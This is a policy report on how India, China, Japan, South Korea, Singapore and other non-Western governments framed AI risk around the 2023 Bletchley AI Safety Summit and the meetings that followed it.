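# Government and public attitudes to AI risk in India and other non-Western states since the 2023 AI Safety Summit

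## The 2023 AI Safety Summit and the states it brought in

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended, and all of them signed the Bletchley Declaration, which accepts that such systems could do catastrophic harm. More than half of the 28 countries are outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, including China, India and some states with little AI industry of their own. It is much less clear how far these governments shared the worry that led Britain to call the meeting, or how far their citizens share it.

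### Why Britain called the meeting

The summit dealt with "frontier AI", which the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can write, translate and program, unlike a system that only plays Go. In late 2023, frontier AI meant mainly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. It puts the cost of developing the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds and expects this to rise soon to hundreds of millions or even billions.

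Some critics disliked this kind of definition because it changes with the technology. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target term" that leaves existing models ungoverned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The complaint matters more in countries that buy AI than in those that build it, because the AI that reaches their citizens is already on sale.

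Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023 (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023) and announced the summit two weeks later, on 7 June. The announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2023), refers to a warning the previous week in which dozens of experts likened the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. It stresses cooperation among "likeminded allies" and does not mention developing countries.

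Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave his reasons for holding the summit a few days before it began. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help criminals with fraud and cyberattacks. In the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity could lose control of it completely. He said people should not lose sleep over this, and conceded that some experts think it will never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the harm would be very grave and only the companies developing AI were testing its safety. He defended inviting China on the ground that a serious strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. China was therefore invited because of its AI industry, and nobody in London presented it as a spokesman for poorer countries.

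The UK government deliberately limited the summit's agenda to misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national policy and to existing bodies such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that the G7, the OECD and GPAI exclude the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. India was an exception, because it was about to chair GPAI, but most developing countries had no seat in the international bodies to which Britain had left discrimination and job loss.

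### Who came and who did not

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) explains that Britain, as host, drew up the guest list. Britain said it wanted a small number of countries that had "already done thinking in this area". The following table lists the non-Western participants, taken from the full list in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

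| Region | Attended and signed | Some of the states not there |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | Mongolia, North Korea |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore | Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam |
| South Asia | India | Bangladesh, Pakistan, Sri Lanka |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Iran, Jordan, Qatar |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Egypt, Ethiopia, South Africa |
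| Latin America | Brazil, Chile | Argentina, Colombia, Peru |

That makes 16 of the 28 countries, or 15 if Türkiye is counted as European. India was the only South Asian state at the summit, although Pakistan and Bangladesh together have more than 400 million people. Fifty-one of Africa's 54 countries were absent, including South Africa, a member of the BRICS group of emerging powers. No country from Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands attended.

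Governments could attend only if invited, so those that were absent may have been just as worried as those that came. The guests were also a skewed sample. If Britain applied its own criterion, it chose governments that already had something to say about AI, and their views are a poor guide to those of their neighbours. The list also changed at the last minute. The attendee list of 31 October, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes New Zealand but not Chile, while the final list includes Chile but not New Zealand. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, and is the only country that the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records as joining later.

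Critics said the summit was too small. A blog post at LSE, the London university, contrasted Sunak's talk of a "truly global" expert panel with his decision to invite only a few countries. By the standards of AI diplomacy, however, the summit was fairly broad. The UN (2024) reported that 118 of its 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven prominent international AI governance initiatives that an advisory body to the Secretary-General had examined. Only seven states belonged to all of them. Slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, list these as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), British ministers said that the Bletchley signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. India and China have about a third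 of the world's population, so the population claim depends heavily on their signatures.

The summit's geographic breadth came mostly from governments. Half of the 40 industry bodies on the attendee list had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Alibaba and Tencent came from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Sony from Japan. The UK government also listed 46 academic and civil society organisations. Only a handful were from outside the West, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the National University of Singapore and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The list included no Indian company, university or civil society group.

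On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of leaders and AI companies to agree on testing new models before and after their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described them as "like-minded governments". China, India, Brazil and the three African states had signed the general declaration the day before, but had no part in the testing agreement, the only agreement that dealt with actual models. The testing statement offers developing countries support with building their own capacity, "as appropriate". Every country at the summit, however, undertook to nominate experts for a report on the state of AI research under the computer scientist Yoshua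 Bengio.

### Four meanings of "AI risk"

A minister who calls AI dangerous may have any of four quite different things in mind.

Frontier risk means serious or catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the first day's roundtables, reports that GPT-4 and similar systems made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on that subject. Its summary says that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk, that the evidence could not rule out such a risk from later ones, and that restrictions on some frontier development, or even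 a pause, might be suitable. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable leaps in capability. Neither summary is a statement of Singaporean or Chinese policy, but two of the three sessions most concerned with frontier risk had chairs from Asia, which counts against the idea that only Westerners take the subject seriously.

Present harms are the damage that AI already does, through deepfakes, fraud, bias, violations of privacy and lost jobs. A typical example is a faked recording of a candidate that spreads in the week before an election. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that many participants wanted governments to treat such harms as urgently as frontier risks. The summary does not attribute this view to any country, so it does not show whether developing states pressed the point harder than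 others. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), the British computer scientist Wendy Hall explained the summit's harmony by suggesting that countries may unite more easily over vague long-term risks than over contentious present problems. If she is right, countries signed the declaration easily partly because it required so little of them.

A government may also fear dependence on foreign technology, or exclusion from it. For example, a health ministry that wants an AI service in a local language may have to rent a foreign model trained mostly on Western data and run it on machines in another country. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and that 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide. They argue that models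 such as GPT-4 and Claude become standards that other countries must use whatever their local needs. Participants at Bletchley also noted that developing countries may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for work on AI with innovators and institutions across Africa.

This fear can conflict with concern about frontier AI. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, offer a poorer country a way to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. Yi Zeng's roundtable observed that nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, even if it proves to have dangerous capabilities. A government that accepts both points has to decide which matters more to it, so one that opposes limits on open models may still believe that frontier risk is real.

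The remaining sense of AI risk is military use, and the usual example is a drone that selects and attacks a target without a human decision. The UK government records that military use was not the main subject on either day of the summit, and points to a separate conference on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had held in February 2023. Defence ministries and arms negotiators handle these questions, often with other rivals in mind, and a state's position on them may differ from what its technology minister says about chatbots.

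### The trouble with "non-Western"

In the table above, non-Western states are those outside Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. This geographical test is easy to apply, but it groups together countries that have little in common. Income per person in Japan and South Korea is more than ten times that of India or Kenya. Japan and South Korea also have defence treaties with the United States, and Israel and Singapore are its close security partners. All four have advanced technology industries. In AI diplomacy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore behave much like members of the Western group. They were the only non-Western states in both the testing agreement at Bletchley and the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). A finding that "non-Western governments" support the testing of frontier models could therefore rest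 on these three alone.

The alternatives to "non-Western" also have faults. "Global South" excludes the rich Asian allies of the United States, but it groups China, which builds frontier models, with countries that have none. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. They too have to separate China from the rest when they describe who holds computing power and expertise. Russia fits none of these labels well, because it is partly in Europe but a political rival of the West. It was not at the Bletchley summit. "Non-Western" remains useful for asking whether concern about frontier AI extends beyond the countries that first put it on the diplomatic agenda, provided that the American allies and China are each treated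 separately.

### What governments say, sign and do, and what their publics think

The summits continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, with Geneva to follow on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Each summit so far has produced speeches and joint texts, but these do not necessarily show a country's attitude to AI risk.

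China's record shows that signing a summit declaration is an unreliable measure of a government's concern about AI. China signed at Bletchley in 2023, attended the Seoul summit in 2024 without signing the Seoul Declaration, and signed in Paris in 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Its concern is unlikely to have disappeared in 2024 and returned a year later. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* calls the reason for the Seoul refusal unclear, and suggests that China was reluctant to back arrangements it sees as centred on the West. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, while more than 60 countries, including China, India and Brazil, endorsed the statement, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A state's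 decision reflects the wording of the text and who else is signing, as well as its view of the danger. When every state signs, as at Bletchley, the signatures don't show which governments are seriously concerned.

A speech, such as the one India's minister gave at Bletchley, shows what a government emphasizes, because the minister chooses which harms to mention and in what order. But speeches aren't binding, and a successor can drop the theme. Laws, budgets and institutions are better evidence of conviction because they require more of a government. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. But action also depends on means and jurisdiction. Under the testing statement, governments ensure the external evaluation of frontier models "developed within their countries", so a state like Rwanda has nothing to evaluate, and its inaction would not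 show indifference.

Public opinion has to be assessed separately from government positions, mainly through surveys, because a population may worry more or less than its ministers do, or about different risks. For example, people may worry about losing their jobs to AI while their diplomats negotiate over biological weapons.

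## What India's ministers said about AI risk in 2023

Indian ministers discussed the risks of AI throughout 2023, usually meaning harm to internet users. Most of these statements came from Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and information technology, and his junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, who represented India at Bletchley. In December, Prime Minister Narendra Modi went much further than either of them.

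### From no regulation to "user harm"

On 5 April 2023 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI, according to Deccan Herald. He conceded that AI carried ethical risks, naming bias and discrimination in decisions, privacy violations, opaque systems, and doubt about who is responsible when AI does harm. None of these is specific to large language models, and he attributed them to the National Strategy for AI of June 2018, published more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

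A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the Indian software company Zoho, had signed an open letter with two others that warned of "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity and called this an "existential question" for all nations, as quoted in Telematics Wire's *India*. Vembu also feared for millions of jobs and wanted the government to rein in AI monopolies, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. Vaishnaw's answer addressed neither catastrophe nor jobs, but he was replying to a member of parliament, Shyam Singh Yadav, and not to the letter, so the omission doesn't show that he rejected its concerns. Indian businessmen were nonetheless warning about frontier risk in the spring of 2023, two months before Britain announced its summit.

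By June the official line sounded different. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came to Delhi hoping to win support for an international AI regulator modelled on the nuclear energy agency. *Sam Altman meets PM Modi* (Das, 2023) reports that Chandrasekhar responded coolly. If such a body ever came about, he said, "more power to it", but India would meanwhile do what was right for its "digital nagriks" (digital citizens) and would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm".

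User harm is injury to people who use online platforms, whether AI or something else causes it. Chandrasekhar said the government had followed the idea since 2014, and the IT ministry used the term to justify the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the country's internet law of 2000. Index on Censorship's *Looking forward challenges facing online speech regulation in India* (2024) quotes the ministry's list of online problems, which includes user harm, threats to women and children, and "organised information wars". Ministers already blamed social media for such problems before they added AI to their concerns.

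India's position changed less between April and June than Mehra (2023) suggests in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which calls the move a U-turn. Vaishnaw had ruled out regulating the growth of AI, and Chandrasekhar never proposed to. Chandrasekhar told the news agency IANS that India would "not regulate use cases" but would oblige all AI platforms to ensure safe use, according to Eastern Mirror's *Won't regulate AI, will create guardrails to curb AI user harm*. A use-case rule sets duties in advance for a particular application, such as software that screens job applicants, whereas a user-harm rule sets no such duties and holds the platform accountable if people get hurt. BW Businessworld's *MoS Chandrasekhar says AI will be regulated only to prevent user harm* reports that he also said he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies.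 He planned no separate AI law, only a chapter of the Digital India Act on "high-risk AI", according to MLex's *India should take lead on global AI regulations, OpenAI's Altman says* (2023).

He also said in June 2023 that AI would not threaten jobs in the next few years, though it might after five to seven, according to Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). He argued that current AI could not reason and that most jobs require reasoning. Mehra objected that India has many routine, low-skill jobs that AI could already do. In mid-2023 the minister regarded AI as a set of tools for narrow tasks, a view that gives little cause to worry about losing control of it, although he allowed that AI might be able to reason within a few years.

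### What the regulator wanted

In 2019, India's telecoms department asked the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for advice on AI in telecoms. TRAI concluded that a framework for telecoms alone made no sense and proposed one for the whole economy. *E-Newsletter August 2023* (TRAI, 2023) summarises the recommendations of 20 July. TRAI recommended that Parliament create an independent Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, which would sort uses of AI by risk. High-risk uses that directly affect people would come under legally binding obligations. TRAI also recommended that India work with other governments to form a global agency for AI.

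This was the regulation of use cases that Chandrasekhar had rejected. TRAI could only make recommendations, and his later answers to parliament do not mention the authority it proposed. One of them, on 2 August, was to an MP who had asked whether ministries assess AI systems before deploying them and whether the public can read the results. Chandrasekhar replied in *AI Solution* (2023), an answer from the IT ministry (MeitY), that the National Informatics Centre checks whether a model is feasible and whether the data are good enough, but does not publish its reports. Such checks assess whether a system is likely to work, but not whether it could do harm, which the British wanted tests of frontier models to find out.

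### The G20 paragraph

India held the 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, and its leaders met in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September. One of the 83 paragraphs in their declaration is about AI. The G20 (2023) leaders list eleven matters that responsible AI must address, including "safety" and "appropriate human oversight", but they explain neither. They promise a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises benefits and "takes into account the risks", and they want AI to serve the UN's development goals. The paragraph does not mention weapons, terrorists or models that escape control.

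The paragraph omits the dangers that Britain was by then preparing a summit on, but this is poor evidence that India was particularly reluctant to address them. Although India chaired the negotiations and the result suited it, the United States, China and Britain agreed to the same words.

### "Is there an AI for bad?"

Chandrasekhar addressed the plenary at Bletchley on 1 November. He called AI "the next big opportunity" and a "kinetic enabler" of India's economy, then said he did not understand phrases like "AI for good". *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), an ANI report published by ThePrint, quotes him as asking, "Is there an AI for bad?" The complaint was odd because his government had put AI "for Good and for All" into a G20 heading less than two months earlier, and odder because the meeting was about AI that helps people build weapons.

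His next sentence makes the remark less dismissive. He said nobody should doubt that the future of technology "must always be for the good", which was a statement of what AI ought to be, not a denial that it can do harm. But the question still fits poorly with the summit's premise that one class of models is dangerous in a way other software is not and needs separate treatment. Chandrasekhar did not make that distinction, and wanted a new regime of accountability for user harm, whether AI or the wider internet caused it.

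The two Indian news agencies that covered the speech differ on whom the minister wanted to hold accountable. ANI reported that it was, confusingly, "those who use the platform". IANS, in a report published by Lokmat Times as *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (2023), reported that he asked for "greater accountability of platforms in ensuring safety and trust" of their users, which fits everything else he said that year.

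He said governments had let innovation run ahead of regulation for ten or fifteen years, which had led to the "toxicity", misinformation and "weaponisation" of social media, and that they should not repeat the mistake with AI. This was a stronger case for early regulation than Vaishnaw had made in April. It resembled the British case for acting before the harm arrives, but the harm he warned of was a repeat of what had already happened with social media.

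Two days later, back in Delhi, he shifted emphasis. He said India had proposed at the summit that technology "should not be demonised" to the point where governments regulate it out of existence, according to DT Next. The two statements are compatible if regulation means holding platforms accountable for injuries while leaving development alone. Each statement also suited its audience, since the first was made to governments worried about AI and the second to an Indian public that included a large software industry. But he also told Mint that India would build on the Bletchley Declaration at the GPAI summit in December (Das, 2023, *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*).

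### What "safety and trust" covered

Chandrasekhar repeatedly used the words "safety and trust". On the second day at Bletchley he said AI should be guided by "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms", according to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal. That makes platforms responsible for protecting users. The dangers he named elsewhere were mainly toxic content, misinformation and the abuse of platforms.

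For Britain, "safety" at the summit meant protection against the misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. Chandrasekhar's use of the word only partly covers misuse. Both meanings include criminals using a model to defraud a bank's customers or break into their accounts. But if a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, the victims may never have used the chatbot, and a platform's duty to its users does not obviously protect them. Chandrasekhar once spoke of "derived user harm", which might stretch to such victims, but he did not say what he meant by it. Loss of control falls almost entirely outside his doctrine, because a model could evade its developers during training, before it has any users.

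ANI reported that he would join the roundtable on the misuse of frontier AI, which covered biological and cyber threats, both subjects on Britain's agenda. The UK government's published summary of the roundtable includes a call for "global and decisive action now", but it names no delegations, so it does not show whether India pressed for that wording. ANI also expected him to raise disinformation and election security on the second day. Misinformation was one of the subjects Britain had deliberately left off the agenda, and India's parliamentary election was months away.

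The government's account of the summit for readers at home, published by IndiaAI, says the Bletchley Declaration is about aligning AI with human intentions and exploring its "full potential". It leaves out the declaration's passage on catastrophic harm. It also reports that Chandrasekhar and his British counterpart, Viscount Camrose, discussed the risks of "User Harm stemming from AI". "User harm" is India's own term, though it may appear only in India's record of the talks.

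### Did the deepfake scandal change anything?

In November 2023 a deepfake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread across Indian social media. A deepfake is a recording that AI has fabricated or altered to look or sound real. The scandal tested the official user-harm doctrine, which was meant to address this kind of injury.

The ministry had known about deepfakes since at least early April, when Chandrasekhar told the upper house that the government was aware of technology that alters a person's image or voice, as Bhattacharjee (2023) reports in *Rules on AI cast specific obligation on intermediaries*. After the video, the government maintained that existing laws were enough, according to *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023), a Gateway House analysis by the former ambassador Rajiv Bhatia. Bhatia suspected that, with an election coming, the government would need more than those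 laws.

On 6 December Chandrasekhar answered Lok Sabha question 522, which was about plans for AI, global rules on it, and the problems it might cause ordinary citizens. His answer, MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), repeats word for word Vaishnaw's 5 April sentence on risk, which listed bias and discrimination, privacy, lack of transparency, and responsibility for harm. It does not mention deepfakes, although the most notorious case in India's history had occurred a month earlier. It also does not mention Bletchley, although the MPs had asked about global rules and India had signed the declaration five weeks before.

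Some of the text around that sentence is new. Chandrasekhar drops Vaishnaw's statement that no law was under consideration. He accepts the need for "guardrails for ethical & safe use", and points to the data protection law that parliament had passed in August and to the existing rules for online platforms, which he says protect citizens from "user harms". The answer changed over the year because it now included the user-harm doctrine, which was complete by June. It shows no sign of influence from the scandal or the summit.

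### Modi's speech and the GPAI declaration

Six days later Modi opened the GPAI summit in New Delhi. *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (PMINDIA, 2023) is mostly about farmers, languages, health and start-ups, but it also covers the risks of AI. He said AI could be the greatest tool of development in the 21st century and could also "play the greatest role in destroying the 21st century". He named deepfakes first, then cyber security, data theft and terrorists getting hold of AI tools or AI-equipped weapons. He called for a global framework for the ethical use of AI, including "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools", and said the world should not waste a moment in completing it.

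Modi's speech was the closest any Indian minister came in 2023 to the British position. He used the word "frontier", wanted tests, and presented the matter as one of protecting humanity. He also asked how much testing a tool needs before its release, and whether auditors could grade AI systems red, yellow or green according to their capabilities. Frontier regulation follows the same logic, since regulators judge a system by what it can do rather than by what someone has already done with it. The danger Modi described came from people, chiefly terrorists, and he did not mention AI escaping human control. India had long pressed other states to take terrorism more seriously.

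The ministers of GPAI's member countries adopted their declaration the next day, and it does not include Modi's proposal. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, threats to intellectual property and personal data, and threats to human rights and democratic values, but does not use the word "frontier". The ministers mention the Bletchley Declaration once, together with the G7's work on AI and the G20 text, as a step towards cooperation. They give much more space to India's plan, as the next chair, to widen access to computing power, data, algorithms and testing facilities, and they make sustainable agriculture a new priority.

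Chandrasekhar told reporters that the declaration sought to spread the benefits of AI to all countries, including the Global South, according to Outlook Business' *Global Partnership on AI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The text uses the phrase "low and middle-income countries" instead of "Global South". Most of the members that approved it were richer states. Sharma and Ramann (2023), in *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, count only four Global South countries among GPAI's 29 members. GPAI was also an older body with its own subjects, and its members had dealt with frontier models elsewhere, so the absence of the word "frontier" from the declaration does not show that poor countries prevailed over rich ones.

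### Acceptance, hedging or replacement

There is fairly good evidence that India accepted the frontier-risk agenda on misuse, but almost none that it did so on loss of control, except its signature of the Bletchley Declaration. Its minister was due to join the summit session on misuse, and Prime Minister Modi then called for frontier AI testing before an audience of foreign ministers and experts. Loss of control does not come up in Modi's text, the December answer, or the press accounts of what Chandrasekhar and Vaishnaw said.

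Sharma and Ramann, writing for the think tank Carnegie India between the two summits, said India had "yet to take a stance on AI governance" and seemed to be assessing the technology before it acted. This supports the view that India was hedging. Hedging explains why India signed the Bletchley Declaration but committed to nothing specific at home, and why Chandrasekhar neither welcomed nor opposed Altman's proposed global regulator. It explains less well why the government's position stayed the same. A hedging government should change its position in response to events, but the government's description of AI risk in parliament did not change by a word between April and December.

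Sharma and Ramann also thought India might replace the frontier agenda by designing its own framework and offering it to the Global South. A good deal of the record supports this. Chandrasekhar raised user harm both at Bletchley and back in India, and he said at Bletchley that a coalition of nations should shape technology, not one or two countries. At GPAI, India won support for its plan on access to computing power. But in Delhi the prime minister asked for protocols for testing frontier AI, which a government set on replacing the frontier agenda is unlikely to have done. The evidence best fits a milder version, in which India kept its own agenda of user harm and access and added the misuse of frontier AI when the occasion called for it.

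Ministers' public statements can't prove what they believed about AI risk. A sentence that the ministry repeated unchanged after eight months was probably copied from a file, so it is better evidence of how the ministry prepares written answers than of what anyone there feared. Modi's warning may reflect real alarm or a speechwriter's sense of what visiting experts wanted to hear. Ministers' silence about loss of control is even harder to interpret. They may have thought the idea fanciful, or seen no use in discussing it when, as Mehra noted, fundamental AI development was happening elsewhere. The IT ministry's statements also don't show what India's defence and intelligence officials believed, or what, if anything, Chandrasekhar said about biological weapons in the closed session at Bletchley.

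## How other non-Western governments positioned themselves in 2023

Besides India, fifteen non-Western governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. China came to the summit with a programme for governing AI that it had announced two weeks earlier. Japan, South Korea and Singapore worked closely with Britain but talked mostly about disinformation and fraud. The two Gulf monarchies that signed spoke of AI's dangers in broad terms. The British records of the summit contain no views attributed to the other nine governments.

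### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment and infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The programme's partners are mostly developing countries. China's UN ambassador then sent the text to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

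The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) warns that AI brings "unpredictable risks" and says that governing it "bears on the future of humanity". It calls on developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also proposes a system of tests based on levels of risk and urges states to work together against misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals.

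That touches on both parts of what Britain meant by frontier risk, misuse and loss of control, and it goes further on control than any Indian minister is known to have gone that year. But the initiative covers all AI and does not single out the most capable models. It does not mention biological weapons or how people might lose control. Its demand for human control appears in a list of good engineering practices, alongside accurate data and traceability. China's government had accepted the principle of human control by October 2023, but the text is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing expected a powerful model to escape that control.

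Much of the initiative is about sovereignty. Under it, suppliers of AI must obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems". A democratic government worried about deepfakes could agree to most of this, but in China the state decides what counts as disinformation, so the same wording also protects its censorship.

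The initiative's sharpest passage concerns access to technology. In it, China argues that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for American sanctions and export controls. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 17 October, the day before Xi's speech. The initiative is unlikely to have been a response, since officials would have had only a day to write it, but the complaint applies equally to the first version of the restrictions, which was already a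 year old. Xi was still objecting to the use of national security to restrict AI in July 2026, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

China also objected to its role in making the rules. It asked for more representation for developing countries and supported talks on an international AI institution within the UN. These positions served China as well as poorer states. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and support from many states in the General Assembly.

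### China's delegate at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, largely repeated the October initiative in his speech at the opening plenary on 1 November. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him asking for tests based on risk levels and for AI that stays under human control, in almost the same words as the initiative. The Reuters journalists Coulter, Sandle and James quote his call for "equal rights to develop and use AI" and for countries to share the technology "on open source terms". Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) that the delegation promoted the initiative and wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI and in the capacity to govern it.

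Hall, writing with Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that Wu did address the summit's own subject, calling for countries to collaborate on reducing the unintended harms of frontier models.

Wu's request for open-source AI was awkward because Yi Zeng's roundtable concluded the same day that open models deserved "particular concern" because they might enable misuse. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that China benefits from open release, which some in the West were beginning to abandon for fear of misuse. He also took Wu's line about equal rights as an allusion to the chip restrictions. Both readings are plausible, since Baidu's ErnieBot, China's rival to ChatGPT, was still behind it in late 2023, and a country that is behind and cannot buy the best chips gains a good deal from models it can download.

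It is harder to judge how worried Chinese officials were. On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected, without offering evidence, that they had cleared it with the authorities first. If so, he said, officials might share the concern, or they might see talks on safety as a way to buy time for China's own AI development. The consistency of the official line is more informative. Xi's government used the same sentence on human control before a Belt and Road audience and at Bletchley, so it did not invent the sentence to please its British hosts. This consistency suggests a settled policy, although officials could have agreed on the wording without being alarmed about AI.

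### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

By November 2023, Japan had done more practical work on advanced models than any other non-Western participant. As chair of the G7, the group of rich democracies, it had started the Hiroshima AI Process in May to write principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. In a statement on the process just before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders said they looked forward to the summit (G7, 2023). According to the UK government, summit participants expected the principles and code to become a baseline for frontier developers.

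Japan's Prime Minister Fumio Kishida described the danger in more ordinary terms, naming fake images and disinformation that disrupt society. He was speaking in Kyoto on 9 October, in a speech the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published as *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023). He proposed technology to prove where information comes from, and wanted rules that would let the whole world, "including the Global South", enjoy the benefits of AI. According to the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), he joined the British summit online and said he would like to work closely with such efforts to create international rules. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023) records that Komori attended the ministerial meeting and used it to present VoiceTra,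 a translation app.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, spoke to the summit's leaders by video. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023) quotes him warning that disinformation threatened elections and that "the digital gap is worsening the economic gap". He presented the Digital Bill of Rights, a set of principles his government had announced in September. His technology minister, Lee Jong-ho, wanted safety and reliability "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023).

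The Korean delegation also pursued the country's commercial and diplomatic interests. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) reports that in bilateral meetings the delegation explained its preference for minimal regulation and asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo. Yoon promised active support for a new international organisation under the UN, much like the one China requested. Because South Korea is a close American ally, it is hard to treat the demand for a UN body as simply a Chinese move against the West. South Korea had also agreed to co-host the next summit, six months later, and Lee said his ministry would consider a framework for testing AI safety and institutes to research it.

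Singapore feared exclusion as a small state and was unusually interested in testing. Josephine Teo, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control, gave an interview to a European audience two weeks later. In the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's virtual interview* (2023), she attributed growing unease about AI to scams, cyberattacks, and misinformation and disinformation, and accepted that governments must address fears for jobs. She did not mention loss of control. On international rules, she asked for smaller and developing countries to have a voice: "It cannot be a few speaking for all of us."

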